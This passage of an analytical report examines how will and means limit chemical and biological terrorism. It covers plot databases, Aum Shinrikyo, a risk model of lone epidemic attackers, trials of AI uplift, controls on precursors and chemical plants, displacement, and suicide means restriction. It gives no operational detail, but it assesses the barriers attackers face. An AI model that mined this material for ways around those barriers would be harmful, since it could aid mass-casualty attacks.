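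A lack of skill does not prevent simple attacks, but it seems to prevent ambitious ones. The share of recorded plots that became attacks differs widely by motive: two of 22 right-wing plots, 70 of 199 Islamist plots, and all 22 plots by opponents of abortion. The last share is probably 100% because nobody recorded the plots that failed, so these shares are a poor measure of skill.

Maryland Today reports that START's Thomas Guarrieri found education did not appear to affect whether an extremist pursued chemical or biological weapons. If doubts about their own ability deterred extremists, educated ones should have tried more often. Extremists devoted to a single issue were more likely to pursue these weapons than Islamists or extremists on the far right or far left. These findings suggest that motive decides who tries, although general education is a crude measure of laboratory skill.

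The database holds slightly more plots that failed or stopped early than attacks. The people behind these plots had at least some will, so something else stopped them. Binder said in a 2024 talk, summarised in START's *UWT Program Lead Presents on Terrorist CBRN Plot Interdiction*, that a high proportion of plots came to light through chance encounters with the police, and relatively few through informants, undercover agents or stings. *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry* gives more weight to surveillance and probable-cause searches. Binder suspects that many of those searches began with a surveillance tip that the public record leaves out.

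If police find plots by chance, they presumably miss others that fail unnoticed. An arrest also shows only that someone wanted to attack, because it stops the plot before anyone learns whether they could have. Plots that people abandoned on their own are more informative, and Binder argues that they may reveal more about terrorists' abilities than successful attacks do. In the dozen that were dropped in favor of a conventional attack, the plotters still wanted to attack but chose a different weapon.

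### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the will and the money. According to Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, its leader wanted to start a war between the United States and Japan and bring down the Japanese government. Between 1990 and 1995 the group produced the nerve agent sarin and tried, without success, to acquire biological agents. Its attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people. (Transformer puts the number at 14.)

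According to figures that Righetti cites, Aum had a fortune of at least $500 million and spent roughly $60 million in today's money on such weapons. That spending was more than 60 times what al-Qaida spent on the September 2001 attacks, which killed over 200 times as many people as the subway attack. The comparison helps explain why other groups have stayed with conventional methods.

The case shows that money and determination were not enough in the 1990s, even for an organisation with its own scientists. It also shows that at least one group had the will to attack, which is evidence against explaining the record entirely by a lack of will. But it is only one group, and it failed thirty years ago. Some of the specialists Righetti interviewed objected that much of the evidence for the difficulty of biological weapons dates from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory methods have since become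 simpler.

### What laboratory practitioners say

The practitioners Olvera interviewed consider diseases both bad weapons and difficult ones, which suggests that attackers lack both the will and the means. Of the biological incidents she lists since the 1980s, which include a *Salmonella* attack meant to influence a local election, only the anthrax letters killed anyone.

How much of this is due to difficulty depends on how many people could succeed, and her two experts' estimates differed about a hundredfold. Matt Sharkey of RAND gave the higher estimate, starting with some 100,000 academic biologists in the United States. Michael Montague gave the lower one, although he included industry and so started with at least four times as many people. They disagreed about how hard one late stage of the work is and whether colleagues would notice a long secret project. Montague assumed that only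 one person in a hundred has unsupervised access to a laboratory for long enough. On his account, the main obstacle for many skilled people is the presence of colleagues, which is another reason to supervise laboratory staff.

### A model of the lone attacker

Righetti's report brings will and means into a single calculation. It covers one narrow danger: an individual, or a group of up to five, who makes a known virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six quantities:

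**A × L × O × R × E × D = expected deaths per year**

*A* is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment. *L* is the share of them who could succeed in a laboratory, and *O* is the share of those who would also get past obstacles outside the laboratory, such as suppliers' checks and the police. *R* is the inclination to attack, *E* is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and *D* is the number of deaths if it does.

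| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Other science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (L) | 20 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
| Success outside the laboratory (O) | 65 per cent | 26 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Capable people (A × L × O) | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Would try in a year (R) | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
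| Releases per 1,000 years | 5.85 | 1.56 | 0.26 |

The number of people is the most certain input, because it comes from degree statistics and surveys of wealth. The chance of laboratory success is much less certain. One published assessment put it at up to 5 per cent for novices and 55 to 75 per cent for highly skilled individuals, while a survey of 46 specialists and 22 forecasters with strong track records implied about 1 per cent for graduates and 11 per cent for PhDs.

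Laboratory success also depends on will. Righetti assumes that 32 per cent of those who put in a month's work would continue for three months, 8 per cent for a year and 4 per cent for two years. In the survey, a graduate's chance of success rose from 0.8 per cent after three months to 7 per cent after twelve. Most of the graduates who would succeed are therefore among the few who would keep going for at least a year. A person who gives up after three months appears to lack the means, but might have acquired them with more determination.

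Righetti looked at comparable undertakings to gauge how likely attackers are to succeed outside the laboratory. Only two of 32 post-war plots to assassinate an American president injured the target, whereas 18 of 23 elaborate robberies succeeded. Ten of 48 recorded attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon succeeded.

The report's summary table labels *O* as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", which would reverse its meaning. This must be a mistake. The text defines *O* as a success rate, the detailed table calls it one, and the highest value belongs to the PhDs, who would otherwise be the likeliest to get caught. The arithmetic agrees. Read as a success rate, *O* gives about 98,000 capable people, close to the 89,000 that Righetti reports from simulations. Read as a failure rate, it gives about 233,000. (One passage sets the rate for people without a doctorate at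 50 per cent instead of 26, which would give about 170,000.)

The three groups together produce 7.7 releases per thousand years, or one every 130 years. Righetti puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at about 20 per cent, by multiplying three rough estimates of 40, 50 and 80 per cent and rounding up. The result is a 0.15 per cent chance of an epidemic each year, or about one every 650 years.

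Deaths are harder to estimate. Based on the record of natural epidemics, Righetti assumes an average of 2.5 million deaths, and multiplying by that gives about 3,800 deaths a year. The report's own figure is 2,000, with a 90 per cent range from 146 to 35,000. That figure is the median of the simulations, though the report calls it "expected deaths". A cost-benefit calculation needs the average, which is higher than the median because the upper tail is so long.

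### Where the inclination figures come from

Righetti counts someone as inclined only if they would spend at least a month in a given year on turning a virus into a weapon. Nobody can observe that directly, so the report compares other rates.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate per person per year |
|---|---|
| Known pursuit of biological agents, for graduates | 1 in 100 million |
| Hadshar's review of groups that might have wanted an epidemic, for graduates | 1 in 450 million |
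| Plots to assassinate a US president | 1 in 400 million |
| Public mass shootings in the US | 1 in 66 million |
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 1 in 3 million |
| Extreme beliefs, multiplied by the share who act on them | 1 in 2.1 billion |
| Survey of specialists, for people without a biology PhD | 1 in 10 million |
| Survey of specialists, for biology PhDs | 1 in 100,000 |

The top row starts from 13 recorded cases since 1993 of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins. Of those whose education Righetti could determine, at least half had a degree. Six or seven cases among 21 million graduates over 30 years gives a rate of about one in 100 million per year. Hadshar reviewed the case histories and asked who might have chosen to cause an epidemic if biology had made it feasible. She found one strong candidate, Aum, and six possible ones, and counted the seven as about 2.5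 cases.

The estimate from beliefs is the most speculative. Righetti estimated the number of people with relevant views, such as hatred of humanity, partly from the size of online forums, then applied rates of action similar to those of jihadists and the far right. Righetti treats the survey answers as an upper limit because some seemed absurd.

The model's values are higher than most of this evidence suggests. According to an appendix, about one person in a billion would make a serious attempt in a given year, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. The model's value for graduates is 0.03 per million, or one in 33 million, which is 30 times as high. It is also twice the American rate of public mass shootings, although Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than such shootings.

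An error in the main text may explain part of the gap. The appendix gives a rate of one presidential assassination plot per 400 million person-years, or about 0.0025 per million, which is correct. The main text uses 32 plots per 400 million person-years and so gives a rate of about 0.1 per million.

Righetti's better reason for a higher figure is that many attempts never become public. American records show about eight ricin incidents this century, or one every three years, yet some specialists felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use the poison. If plots to cause an epidemic are equally under-recorded, a thirtyfold increase is defensible, but the model's inclination figure then depends mainly on private impressions of what is missing from the records. Dividing all three inclination figures by 30 would reduce the yearly chance of an epidemic to 0.005 per cent, or about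 one every 20,000 years.

PhDs are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model but account for three-quarters of the risk, largely because Righetti assumes they are ten times as inclined to attack as other graduates. Righetti's reasons are that PhDs know such an attack is possible and have a better chance of success, and that the man suspected of sending the anthrax letters was an anthrax researcher. Guarrieri's finding on education does not support this assumption, though it did not concern PhDs in particular. If PhDs were only as inclined as other graduates, the yearly chance would fall to about 0.05 per cent.

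### What AI might change

Righetti built the model to convert tests of AI systems into estimates of risk. In the main scenario, AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates in a trial to complete the laboratory work, and a panel of judges finds that it also helps them plan an attack to a satisfactory standard. Graduates' laboratory success rate then rises from 1 to 11 per cent, and PhDs' from 20 to 40 per cent. Righetti also doubles the inclination to attack for everyone except the PhDs, reasoning that more people will try something that has become easier.

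The yearly chance of an epidemic rises to 1.05 per cent, or about one epidemic a century, and most of the risk now comes from graduates instead of PhDs. Multiplying the central figures by hand gives 1.1 per cent, or 0.7 per cent without the assumed increase in willingness to attack. Nearly half of the added risk therefore comes from that increase, for which there is no direct evidence.

In the model, raising both will and means adds more expected deaths than the two changes would add separately. If only graduates' rate of laboratory success rises, to 10 per cent, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their inclination to attack rises, to one per million, expected deaths stay below 33,000 a year. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

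Six specialists and five of the forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. The specialists included Gary Ackerman, who had judged with Kallenborn that terrorism on a civilisation-ending scale was extremely unlikely.

| | Yearly chance of an epidemic now (90 per cent range) | With the specified AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15 per cent (0.02 to 1.4) | 1.05 per cent (0.15 to 12.75) |
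| All 11 reviewers | 0.1 per cent (0.01 to 1) | 0.6 per cent (0.1 to 3.3) |
| The six specialists | 0.2 per cent (0.01 to 1) | 0.6 per cent (0.08 to 4.3) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft before they answered, which probably drew their figures towards the ones in it. The medians also hide large differences between reviewers, whose ranges for some inputs did not always overlap. For the present risk, the top of everyone's range is at least 70 times the bottom.

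A newer trial bears on whether AI has reached the specified level. According to Transformer, the trial, published in early 2026 by the nonprofit Active Site, had 153 novices attempt five biology tasks in a laboratory. Some had help from a leading language model of mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. Between 5 and 7 per cent of each group completed the three core tasks, with no significant difference between the groups. Participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource.

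In spring 2025 an OpenAI model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a written test of diagnosing problems with experiments, but knowing the answer evidently does not give a beginner the manual skill to carry it out. Similarly, when experts tried to misuse newer models in exercises, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices.

The trial is a limited test of Righetti's scenario. If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the difference between them is seven or eight percentage points either way. A ten-point gain from the mid-2025 model is therefore unlikely, provided that the tasks were a fair substitute for those in the scenario, but a gain of several points is still possible. Stronger models have also followed. OpenAI described one in December 2025 as "on the cusp" of helping novices to cause severe biological harm, and in February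 2026 Anthropic released what it called its strongest biology model to date, with extra safeguards.

The practitioners' other point, that diseases make bad weapons, does not depend on skill. Olvera notes that AI's help with planning also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier. If all kinds of attack become easier together, someone who would have chosen a bomb still has reason to choose one. This doesn't apply to the rare person whose goal is an epidemic.

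### Observations that would separate will from means

The most direct test is how people who already have the means behave. If skilled people attack no more often than anyone else, giving others the skill should add few attacks per person, though it could still add many in total. About 150,000 biology PhDs over 20 years amount to about 3 million person-years. If none of them has tried to start an epidemic in that time, the rule of three puts their rate of attempts below about one per million a year. That would rule out the specialists' survey answer of ten per million, which implies about 30 attempts, unless nearly all of those attempts went unnoticed. The absence of attempts would be consistent with both Righetti's 0.3 per million and a figure a hundred times smaller.

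Failed attempts would be more useful than successful ones for telling whether attackers lack the will or the means. If they lack the will, there should be few attempts of any kind, but if they lack the means, there should be many clumsy attempts and many plotters who switch to easier weapons. The record of chemical plots looks more like a lack of means, with hundreds of failures and a dozen known switches. For contagious diseases, there are too few cases of either sort to tell. Researchers could learn more by establishing why each abandoned plot ended, and Binder has asked police forces to talk to researchers about how plots came to light.

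The effects of will and means are also easier to tell apart when only will changes. The chemical and biological attacks Binder records cluster in three surges, which he traces to Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaida's Iraqi branch in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. Industrial chemicals were available before, between and after these surges. The surges came when an organisation was determined to use them, although the Islamic State also gained territory that gave it better means.

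The opposite case is a change in means while will stays the same. If repeated trials showed that AI had made novices much more capable, and attempts did not increase over the following years, that would be good evidence that a lack of will limits attacks. A rise in attempts would show that difficulty had been deterring people. Researchers can already study a change in means with ordinary chemicals, because governments have made some of them harder to buy.

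## What happened when controls on materials changed

Governments rarely change controls to test whether they work, so researchers rely on natural experiments, comparing outcomes with and without a control that changed for other reasons. For hazardous materials, the best candidates are the restrictions on bomb ingredients in Northern Ireland, the European Union's rules on explosives precursors, and an American security programme for chemical plants that lapsed in 2023. Nobody has measured how many attacks any of these controls prevented, so the evidence is indirect.

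### Northern Ireland

The Provisional IRA, the main armed group fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, made many of its bombs from chemicals with ordinary uses. The authorities responded by restricting individual chemicals. The National Academies judged that this narrow approach allowed the group to change its tactics "while maintaining the amount of damage caused".

The restrictions did not stop the bombing. It is harder to show that they achieved nothing, because damage can stay steady when two opposite changes cancel out. If growing skill would have raised the damage by a third, and the restrictions cut it by a quarter, the total would have stayed the same. The group gained experience, and in the 1980s it also received weapons and explosives from Libya, which no rule on ordinary chemicals could have kept out. Meanwhile, soldiers, police and informers were working to reduce the damage.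 The total damage alone is not enough to separate these effects.

The Provisional IRA was also unusually able to adapt, because it had money, experienced bomb-makers and decades to experiment. A lone attacker who cannot get a chemical has far fewer ways to replace it, so the IRA probably came close to the most that attackers can do to get around a control.

Based partly on Northern Ireland's experience, the National Academies concluded that restricting a single chemical, as the United States had proposed for ammonium nitrate, could not adequately reduce the threat. Its committee listed 28 chemicals of concern, ten in the highest-priority group, and warned that any of the other 18 could become a priority at any time. Covering more chemicals leaves attackers fewer alternatives but affects many more lawful buyers. Northern Ireland is good evidence against narrow restrictions, but it does not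 show that broad ones justify the burden they impose.

### The European rules on explosives precursors

The EU's first common rules on explosives precursors entered into force in March 2013 and applied from September 2014. In 2018, the European Commission evaluated the rules and found that attacks involving precursors and deaths in terrorist bombings had both risen significantly since 2013. It also called the rules "a key factor" in preventing attacks.

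Both statements can be true if there would have been more attacks without the rules, but the Commission did not estimate how many more. The increase does not show that the rules failed, because the Islamic State was directing and inspiring attacks in Europe during those years. The same network carried out the attacks in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016. Some member states had also only recently put the rules into practice.

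There is better evidence that the chemicals became harder to buy. Twelve national authorities, or 70 per cent of those that sent in assessments, said that availability to the public had clearly fallen. A country that regularly sends test buyers into shops also reported a decline. But the restricted chemicals were still on sale online, and compliance was inconsistent. In one country that required sellers to register purchases, inspectors found breaches in over a quarter of more than 250 checks. The rules reduced access without ending it, so they could have prevented some attacks.

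In one member state that had faced many attempts to misuse precursors, the yearly number of police cases involving these chemicals fell by a third. This is the Commission's closest measure of an effect on crime, but it is hard to interpret because the Commission did not give the number of cases. If cases fell from 15 to 10, chance alone would produce a count of 10 or fewer about 12 per cent of the time, but if they fell from 150 to 100, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A country with unusually many cases is also likely to have fewer later, whatever it does, and police may record fewer cases because they detect fewer.

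The licensing figures are more informative about lawful buyers. People across the EU had applied for fewer than 1,000 licences since the rules began, and authorities had granted fewer than 500. Approval rates ranged from 1 to 86 per cent across countries. Authorities often refused licences because a weaker, unrestricted product would do the job. The Commission concluded that most people had found substitutes, though some may have given up or never heard of the rules.

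Because there are so few applicants, authorities could easily check what later happened to the people they refused. Suppose they followed 500 of them for ten years. In the earlier comparison, about one in 50 million American adults becomes a terrorist killer each year. At that rate, the expected number of killers among the 500 would be 0.0001, so finding even one would be strong evidence that licensing reaches dangerous people. Finding none would be less informative, because the most dangerous buyers may never apply.

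Another possible test is to compare attacks in countries with different rules. In February 2018, 20 member states had bans on public access to at least some of the restricted chemicals, and eight licensed access to all of them. A simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. Officials told the Commission that the priority a country gives to precursors may depend on its risk of attack, so the countries with the strictest rules may also face the greatest danger. Buyers can also cross borders. Fourteen officials and business representatives reported more attempts by the public to buy from countries with looser rules. If attackers do the same, a strict country can look safer than a lenient one even when its rules have not reduced the total number of attacks.

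The EU replaced the 2013 rules with stricter ones that applied from February 2021. According to EU Reporter's *Entry into force of more stringent rules for explosives*, the new rules banned more substances, limited licences to certain chemicals and treated online and offline sales alike. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists 16 member states with a ban and eight with some form of licensing.

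The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) set 2 February 2026 as the date for evaluating its new rules. The European Commission held a public consultation between March and June 2025 and was still working on the evaluation that November. By then it had already decided to change the rules. Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff*, a page on a Norwegian site that follows EU law, reproduces the Commission's plan of July 2024 to fix "the shortcomings identified by the evaluation" and perhaps cover other high-risk chemicals. The Commission then promised a legislative proposal in 2026 in its internal security strategy, *ProtectEU* (2025). The evaluation may still improve the details of that proposal.

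A fall in bombings since 2021 would not settle whether the stricter rules work, because the Islamic State's loss of its last territory in Syria in 2019 could also explain it. In its counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026, the European Commission said that terrorists had expanded their methods, from drones and 3D-printed weapons to knives and vehicles, and that access to the means of attack "needs to be further restricted". Rules on precursors don't restrict access to knives or vehicles, and if attackers are turning to these because explosives have become harder to make, the rules are partly responsible for the change.

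### The lapse of the American chemical security programme

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a US federal programme that began in 2007, protected chemicals where companies made, used or stored them. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the programme worked and what happened after it ended. Officials classed about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, mainly because of the amounts and concentrations of dangerous chemicals they held. These sites had to meet 18 security standards, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years.

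The programme also required sites to check staff and unescorted visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist. The checks began at the highest-risk sites in December 2015 and expanded to the rest in July 2019. About 500,000 people were under continuous vetting when the programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. Since then, owners have decided for themselves how much security their sites need, and they cannot check anyone against the watchlist because only the government can search it.

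The lapse avoids one common problem with before-and-after comparisons, because no run of attacks prompted it. The programme's legal authority simply expired.

There is little data on how the programme's lapse in July 2023 affected security. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, told GAO that it had not assessed the effects. CISA no longer keeps the old inspection data in a readily accessible form, and GAO judged the data too unreliable to use. CISA also lost the power to require new information from the sites. Researchers therefore cannot easily compare the sites' security before and after the lapse, let alone the number of attacks.

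If security got worse after 2024, either the lapse or staff cuts at CISA could be responsible. CISA's active chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. The agency cut most of the on-site assessments it had offered under a voluntary programme, and companies told GAO they no longer knew whom to call. The effect of the lapse may also be gradual, because companies do not usually remove fences and cameras when a law expires but may be slower to replace them.

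#### What the vetting found

The Department of Homeland Security told GAO that vetting had identified 13 people on the watchlist. Vetting cost the agency about $500,000 a year for roughly eight years, or about $300,000 per match, not counting what companies spent. GAO considered the matches evidence of a real danger and recommended that CISA develop voluntary vetting. The department rejected the recommendation, citing legal, privacy and resource problems.

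GAO does not report what became of the 13 people who matched the watchlist, and a match does not show that someone was planning an attack. Jenkins's figures imply that about one in 38,000 American jihadist sympathisers carries out an attack in a given year. At that rate, 13 people would carry out about one attack every 2,900 years. People on a watchlist are presumably more dangerous than people who express sympathy to a pollster, but even if they were 100 times as likely to attack, the 13 would carry out only about one attack every 29 years. That risk could still justify an inexpensive check at a site where one attack might kill thousands. The calculation leaves out anyone who did not apply for a job because they would be vetted.

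CISA officials and all the companies and trade associations that GAO interviewed called the loss of vetting the most significant challenge since the programme ended. Their agreement is notable because companies often complain about security rules. But GAO spoke to only six companies, chosen partly for convenience, and warns that their views may not represent the industry.

#### What the years since the lapse can show

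Binder's database, which runs to 2024, records no chemical, biological or radiological attack in the United States after the lapse, but it does not cover ordinary bombings. In May 2025 a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Federal prosecutors charged a second man with supplying chemicals for explosives. The case concerned chemicals in private hands, whereas the programme mainly aimed to prevent thefts from chemical plants and attacks on them.

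Suppose there has been no attack of the kind the programme was meant to stop. Suppose also that such attacks happened at a rate of 0.02 a year while it was in force, or one every 50 years on average, and that the lapse might have raised the rate fivefold, to 0.1 a year. By early December 2026, 3.4 years had passed since the lapse. The Poisson model gives the chance of each outcome.

| Attacks in 3.4 years | If the rate stayed at 0.02 a year | If the rate rose to 0.1 a year |
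|---|---|---|
| None | 93 per cent | 71 per cent |
| One | 6 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Two or more | 0.2 per cent | 5 per cent |

Even if the rate of attacks rose fivefold, the most likely result would still be no attack. Someone who initially thought such an increase was as likely as no increase would, after seeing no attack, still put the chance of an increase at 43 per cent. It would take about 37 years without an attack for that record to be 20 times as probable under the unchanged rate as under the higher one.

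The result depends heavily on what counts as an attack. If the Palm Springs bombing counted, the record would contain one attack instead of none, and the same person's estimate would rise to 79 per cent. But a definition wide enough to include that bombing would also include earlier bombings, so the starting rate would be higher than 0.02 and the estimate would have to be recalculated. Anyone studying the lapse should choose the definition before looking at the cases, because otherwise they could reach either conclusion by choosing which cases to include.

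Counting attacks is a particularly poor way to monitor these sites because the worst cases could be so large. Officials told GAO that the possible harm ranges from deaths at the facility to the equivalent of a nuclear explosion. The department estimates that more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a facility that uses high-risk chemicals. Thefts, break-ins and unexplained losses are likely to be more common than attacks, and changes in them could show up within a few years. A survey could also show how many of the 3,200 sites have dropped their old safeguards. CISA could ask sites to report some of this voluntarily, though those with the weakest security might be the least willing to answer.

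### Displacement to other methods

Displacement occurs when a government restricts one material, method, target or place and attackers shift to another. The best-known study of displacement in terrorism concerns airports. In January 1973, US airports began screening all passengers, mainly with metal detectors. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler examined the effect in a 1993 article in the American Political Science Review, using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They divided the attacks into types, such as hijackings, other kinds of hostage-taking and assassinations. They used a statistical model to predict the number of attacks of each type from past counts of all the types, and tested whether the numbers shifted when a new policy began.

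Hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, but other kinds of hostage-taking, which the detectors could not prevent, increased. Enders and Sandler found a similar pattern after the United States fortified its embassies. Attacks on American interests fell in the long run, but assassinations rose. In both cases, a study that counted only attacks on the protected target would have overstated the benefit.

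This research has advantages over studies of chemical controls. Hijackings were common before 1973, screening had a clear starting date, and the data covered the methods attackers were likely to use instead. But in February 1973, within weeks of the start of screening, the United States and Cuba also agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, which made Cuba, a favourite destination, much less attractive. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the fall in hijackings was due to the detectors.

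The results also do not translate directly to hazardous materials. Someone who wants hostages can seize a building instead of an aircraft. An attacker who wants to kill people in a crowd has many substitutes for a homemade bomb, so controls on precursors would probably cause considerable displacement to other methods. The rare person who wants to start an epidemic has no close substitute for a pathogen. If a control denied them the pathogen, they might still carry out a smaller attack, but the control would have prevented an epidemic, which is the outcome that matters most.

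#### Why displacement is hard to see

When attackers move from a rare method to a common one, the fall in the first is much easier to detect than the rise in the second. Suppose a country has ten attacks a year with a certain chemical and 100 with guns, knives and vehicles. A ban ends the chemical attacks, but every attacker switches to another of these methods. Chemical attacks drop from ten to zero, which would almost never happen by chance, so the ban looks like a success within a year. The other attacks rise from 100 to 110, but they could easily vary by 20 from year to year without any change in the underlying rate. Researchers would need more than six years of data to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, even if they knew the old rate exactly.

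An evaluation that ends after two or three years will tend to capture the benefit of a control but miss any later shift to other methods. This shift is even harder to detect with hazardous materials because attacks are so rare. If a country would otherwise have one chemical attack a decade, and the attacker uses a gun instead, nobody could find the extra shooting in the crime statistics.

Individual cases provide better evidence that people switch methods. In a dozen cases in Binder's study, plotters abandoned their original plans and turned to conventional ones. These cases show that displacement happens, but not how often controls cause it. The National Academies pointed to attacks with knives, firearms and vehicles as evidence that terrorists would still have options if bombs became impossible. But the Islamic State was urging followers to use simple weapons at the time, so the spread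 of these attacks does not show that rules on chemicals pushed attackers towards such weapons.

A control can also prevent attacks by methods it does not cover. When the German shop reported its customers in 2015, police found a pipe bomb and an assault rifle as well as the chemicals. If attackers often keep several kinds of weapon, a report about one can lead police to the others. Rules that expose buyers therefore have an advantage over rules that only turn them away, because someone who is refused a chemical and leaves unnoticed can still use any other weapons they have.

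### How little anyone has evaluated

The shortage of good evidence extends well beyond chemicals. In 2006 the criminologists Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley reviewed research on counter-terrorism for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. Of the more than 20,000 works on terrorism they found, only seven evaluated a counter-terrorism measure with even moderate rigour. Some of those measures appeared to have no effect or to make matters worse.

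The seven studies examined measures such as airport screening, embassy security, tougher punishment and military retaliation. None tested a rule on who may buy or handle a hazardous material. Several came from Enders, Sandler and their colleagues and covered much the same period, so the seven were not independent tests. Later Campbell reviews on terrorism have mostly examined efforts to prevent radicalisation rather than controls on materials.

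The gap in the evidence is partly unavoidable, since no government will assign access to dangerous chemicals at random. But governments could introduce milder measures, such as training for shop staff, in some regions before others, and compare how many test purchases shops refuse to see whether the training makes sellers more careful. Researchers can tell whether fewer people die only when the harm is common enough to measure, and some of the best evidence comes from rules on materials that people use to harm themselves.

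## Evidence from suicide, acid attacks, drugs and mass shootings

The effect of a restriction is much easier to measure when the harm is common. England and Wales had 5,714 suicides in 1963. If a yearly total that large varied only by chance, it would rarely differ from its average by more than about 150, so a measure that prevented one death in ten would be noticeable within a year. For attacks that happen once a decade, it takes about two centuries to detect even a halving of the rate.

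Evidence from more common harms may not apply to terrorism because the people involved have different motives. Someone in a suicidal crisis, a rejected suitor planning an acid attack and a drug producer may each react to a restriction differently from someone planning a terrorist attack. Large numbers of cases also make it easy to see that a total has changed, but they don't make it easy to see why it changed.

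### Coal gas in Britain

Until the 1960s, the gas that British homes used for cooking and heating came mostly from coal and contained poisonous carbon monoxide. The gas industry gradually replaced coal gas with cheaper, less toxic gas, and then with natural gas, which contains no carbon monoxide. The change was not meant to prevent suicide, so it is a good natural experiment.

Clark and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they kept rising in most other European countries. Domestic gas accounted for 40 per cent of suicides in 1963 and almost none in 1975. On these figures, annual gas suicides fell by about 2,300, while suicides by other methods rose by only about 270. Clark and Mayhew concluded that blocking opportunities can work "even for deeply motivated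 acts", and that this strengthens the case for preventing crime in the same way.

Other evidence suggests that more people switched methods. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) confirmed that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content fell, and Kreitman doubted that better psychiatric care or voluntary agencies could explain the decline. But he found that suicides by other methods had generally increased, markedly in some groups. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021), a review, gives rates for several countries that made the same change. The table shows how much each rate rose or fell.

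| Change in suicides per 100,000 people | Domestic gas | Other methods | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | −8.7 | +0.7 | −8.0 |
| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | −4.0 | +3.1 | −0.9 |
| Switzerland, 1954 to 1965 | −1.9 | −2.2 | −4.1 |
| Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | −1.4 | +3.4 | +2.1 |

In Scotland, the rise in suicides by other methods offset about three-quarters of the fall in gas suicides. In the Netherlands, the rise was two and a half times as large as the fall, so people who would otherwise have used gas cannot account for all of it. Other factors were increasing suicides there and reducing them in Switzerland, so a before-and-after comparison in one country cannot show exactly how many people switched methods.

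Lim and colleagues examined 29 restrictions on gases, pesticides and medicines. After a restriction, suicides by the restricted method fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000 people, while suicides by other methods barely changed, falling by a median of 0.09. If everyone had switched methods and nothing else had changed, suicides by other methods would have risen by as much as those by the restricted method fell.

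They also tested whether suicides by other methods rose most where suicides by the restricted poison fell most. They found a slope of −0.06, with a margin of error from −0.25 to 0.14, and wrote that complete substitution would give a slope of −1. This test is weaker than it looks because their published equation predicts the change in suicides by the restricted poison from the change in suicides by other methods, which varied much more between places. With that equation, even complete substitution would give a slope of only about −0.2, which is inside the margin of error. The medians are better evidence that many people did not switch.

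### Pesticides in Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka had one of the world's highest suicide rates in the mid-1990s, and pesticides caused about four in five of the deaths. The government had been banning the most toxic products in stages, and suicides fell by 44 per cent between 1995 and 2005. It then phased out three more pesticides between 2008 and 2011.

Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, measured the effect of these later bans by projecting forward the trend in police records from 2001 to 2010 and comparing it with what happened. In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than the trend implied, 394 more suicides by other methods, and 495 fewer in total. Switching therefore offset about two-fifths of the fall in pesticide suicides. The figures do not add up exactly because each comes from a separate model. The paper's text gives 645 extra deaths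 by other methods, but the 394 in its table fits the total much better.

Knipe and colleagues considered other explanations. Unemployment was falling and health care may have been improving, but such gradual changes would not produce a sudden drop. Farmers used less pesticide overall from 2010, but use partly recovered in 2013 while pesticide suicides continued to fall.

Hospital records help to explain how the bans saved lives. In *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka*, Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues (2024) studied 79,780 patients who had poisoned themselves. After the bans on highly hazardous products, pesticides' share of these poisonings fell by 18 per cent, but the share of pesticide poisonings that killed the patient fell by 67 per cent. Most of the benefit came from people who still took a pesticide but survived because it was less toxic. Bans on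 products of low toxicity did not reduce poisonings, and the share of patients who died rose after these bans, possibly because some people switched to more dangerous substances.

The type of control seems to matter too. Lim and colleagues found that deaths fell more often after bans on pesticides than after rules that limited purchases to licensed workers. Britain introduced such a licence for one weedkiller in 1972, but suicides with it rose from between five and ten in 1971 to 30 in 1977. A similar licence in Finland preceded a fall of about four-fifths. Licences can therefore work, but they do not control who can reach a product stored in a farm shed.

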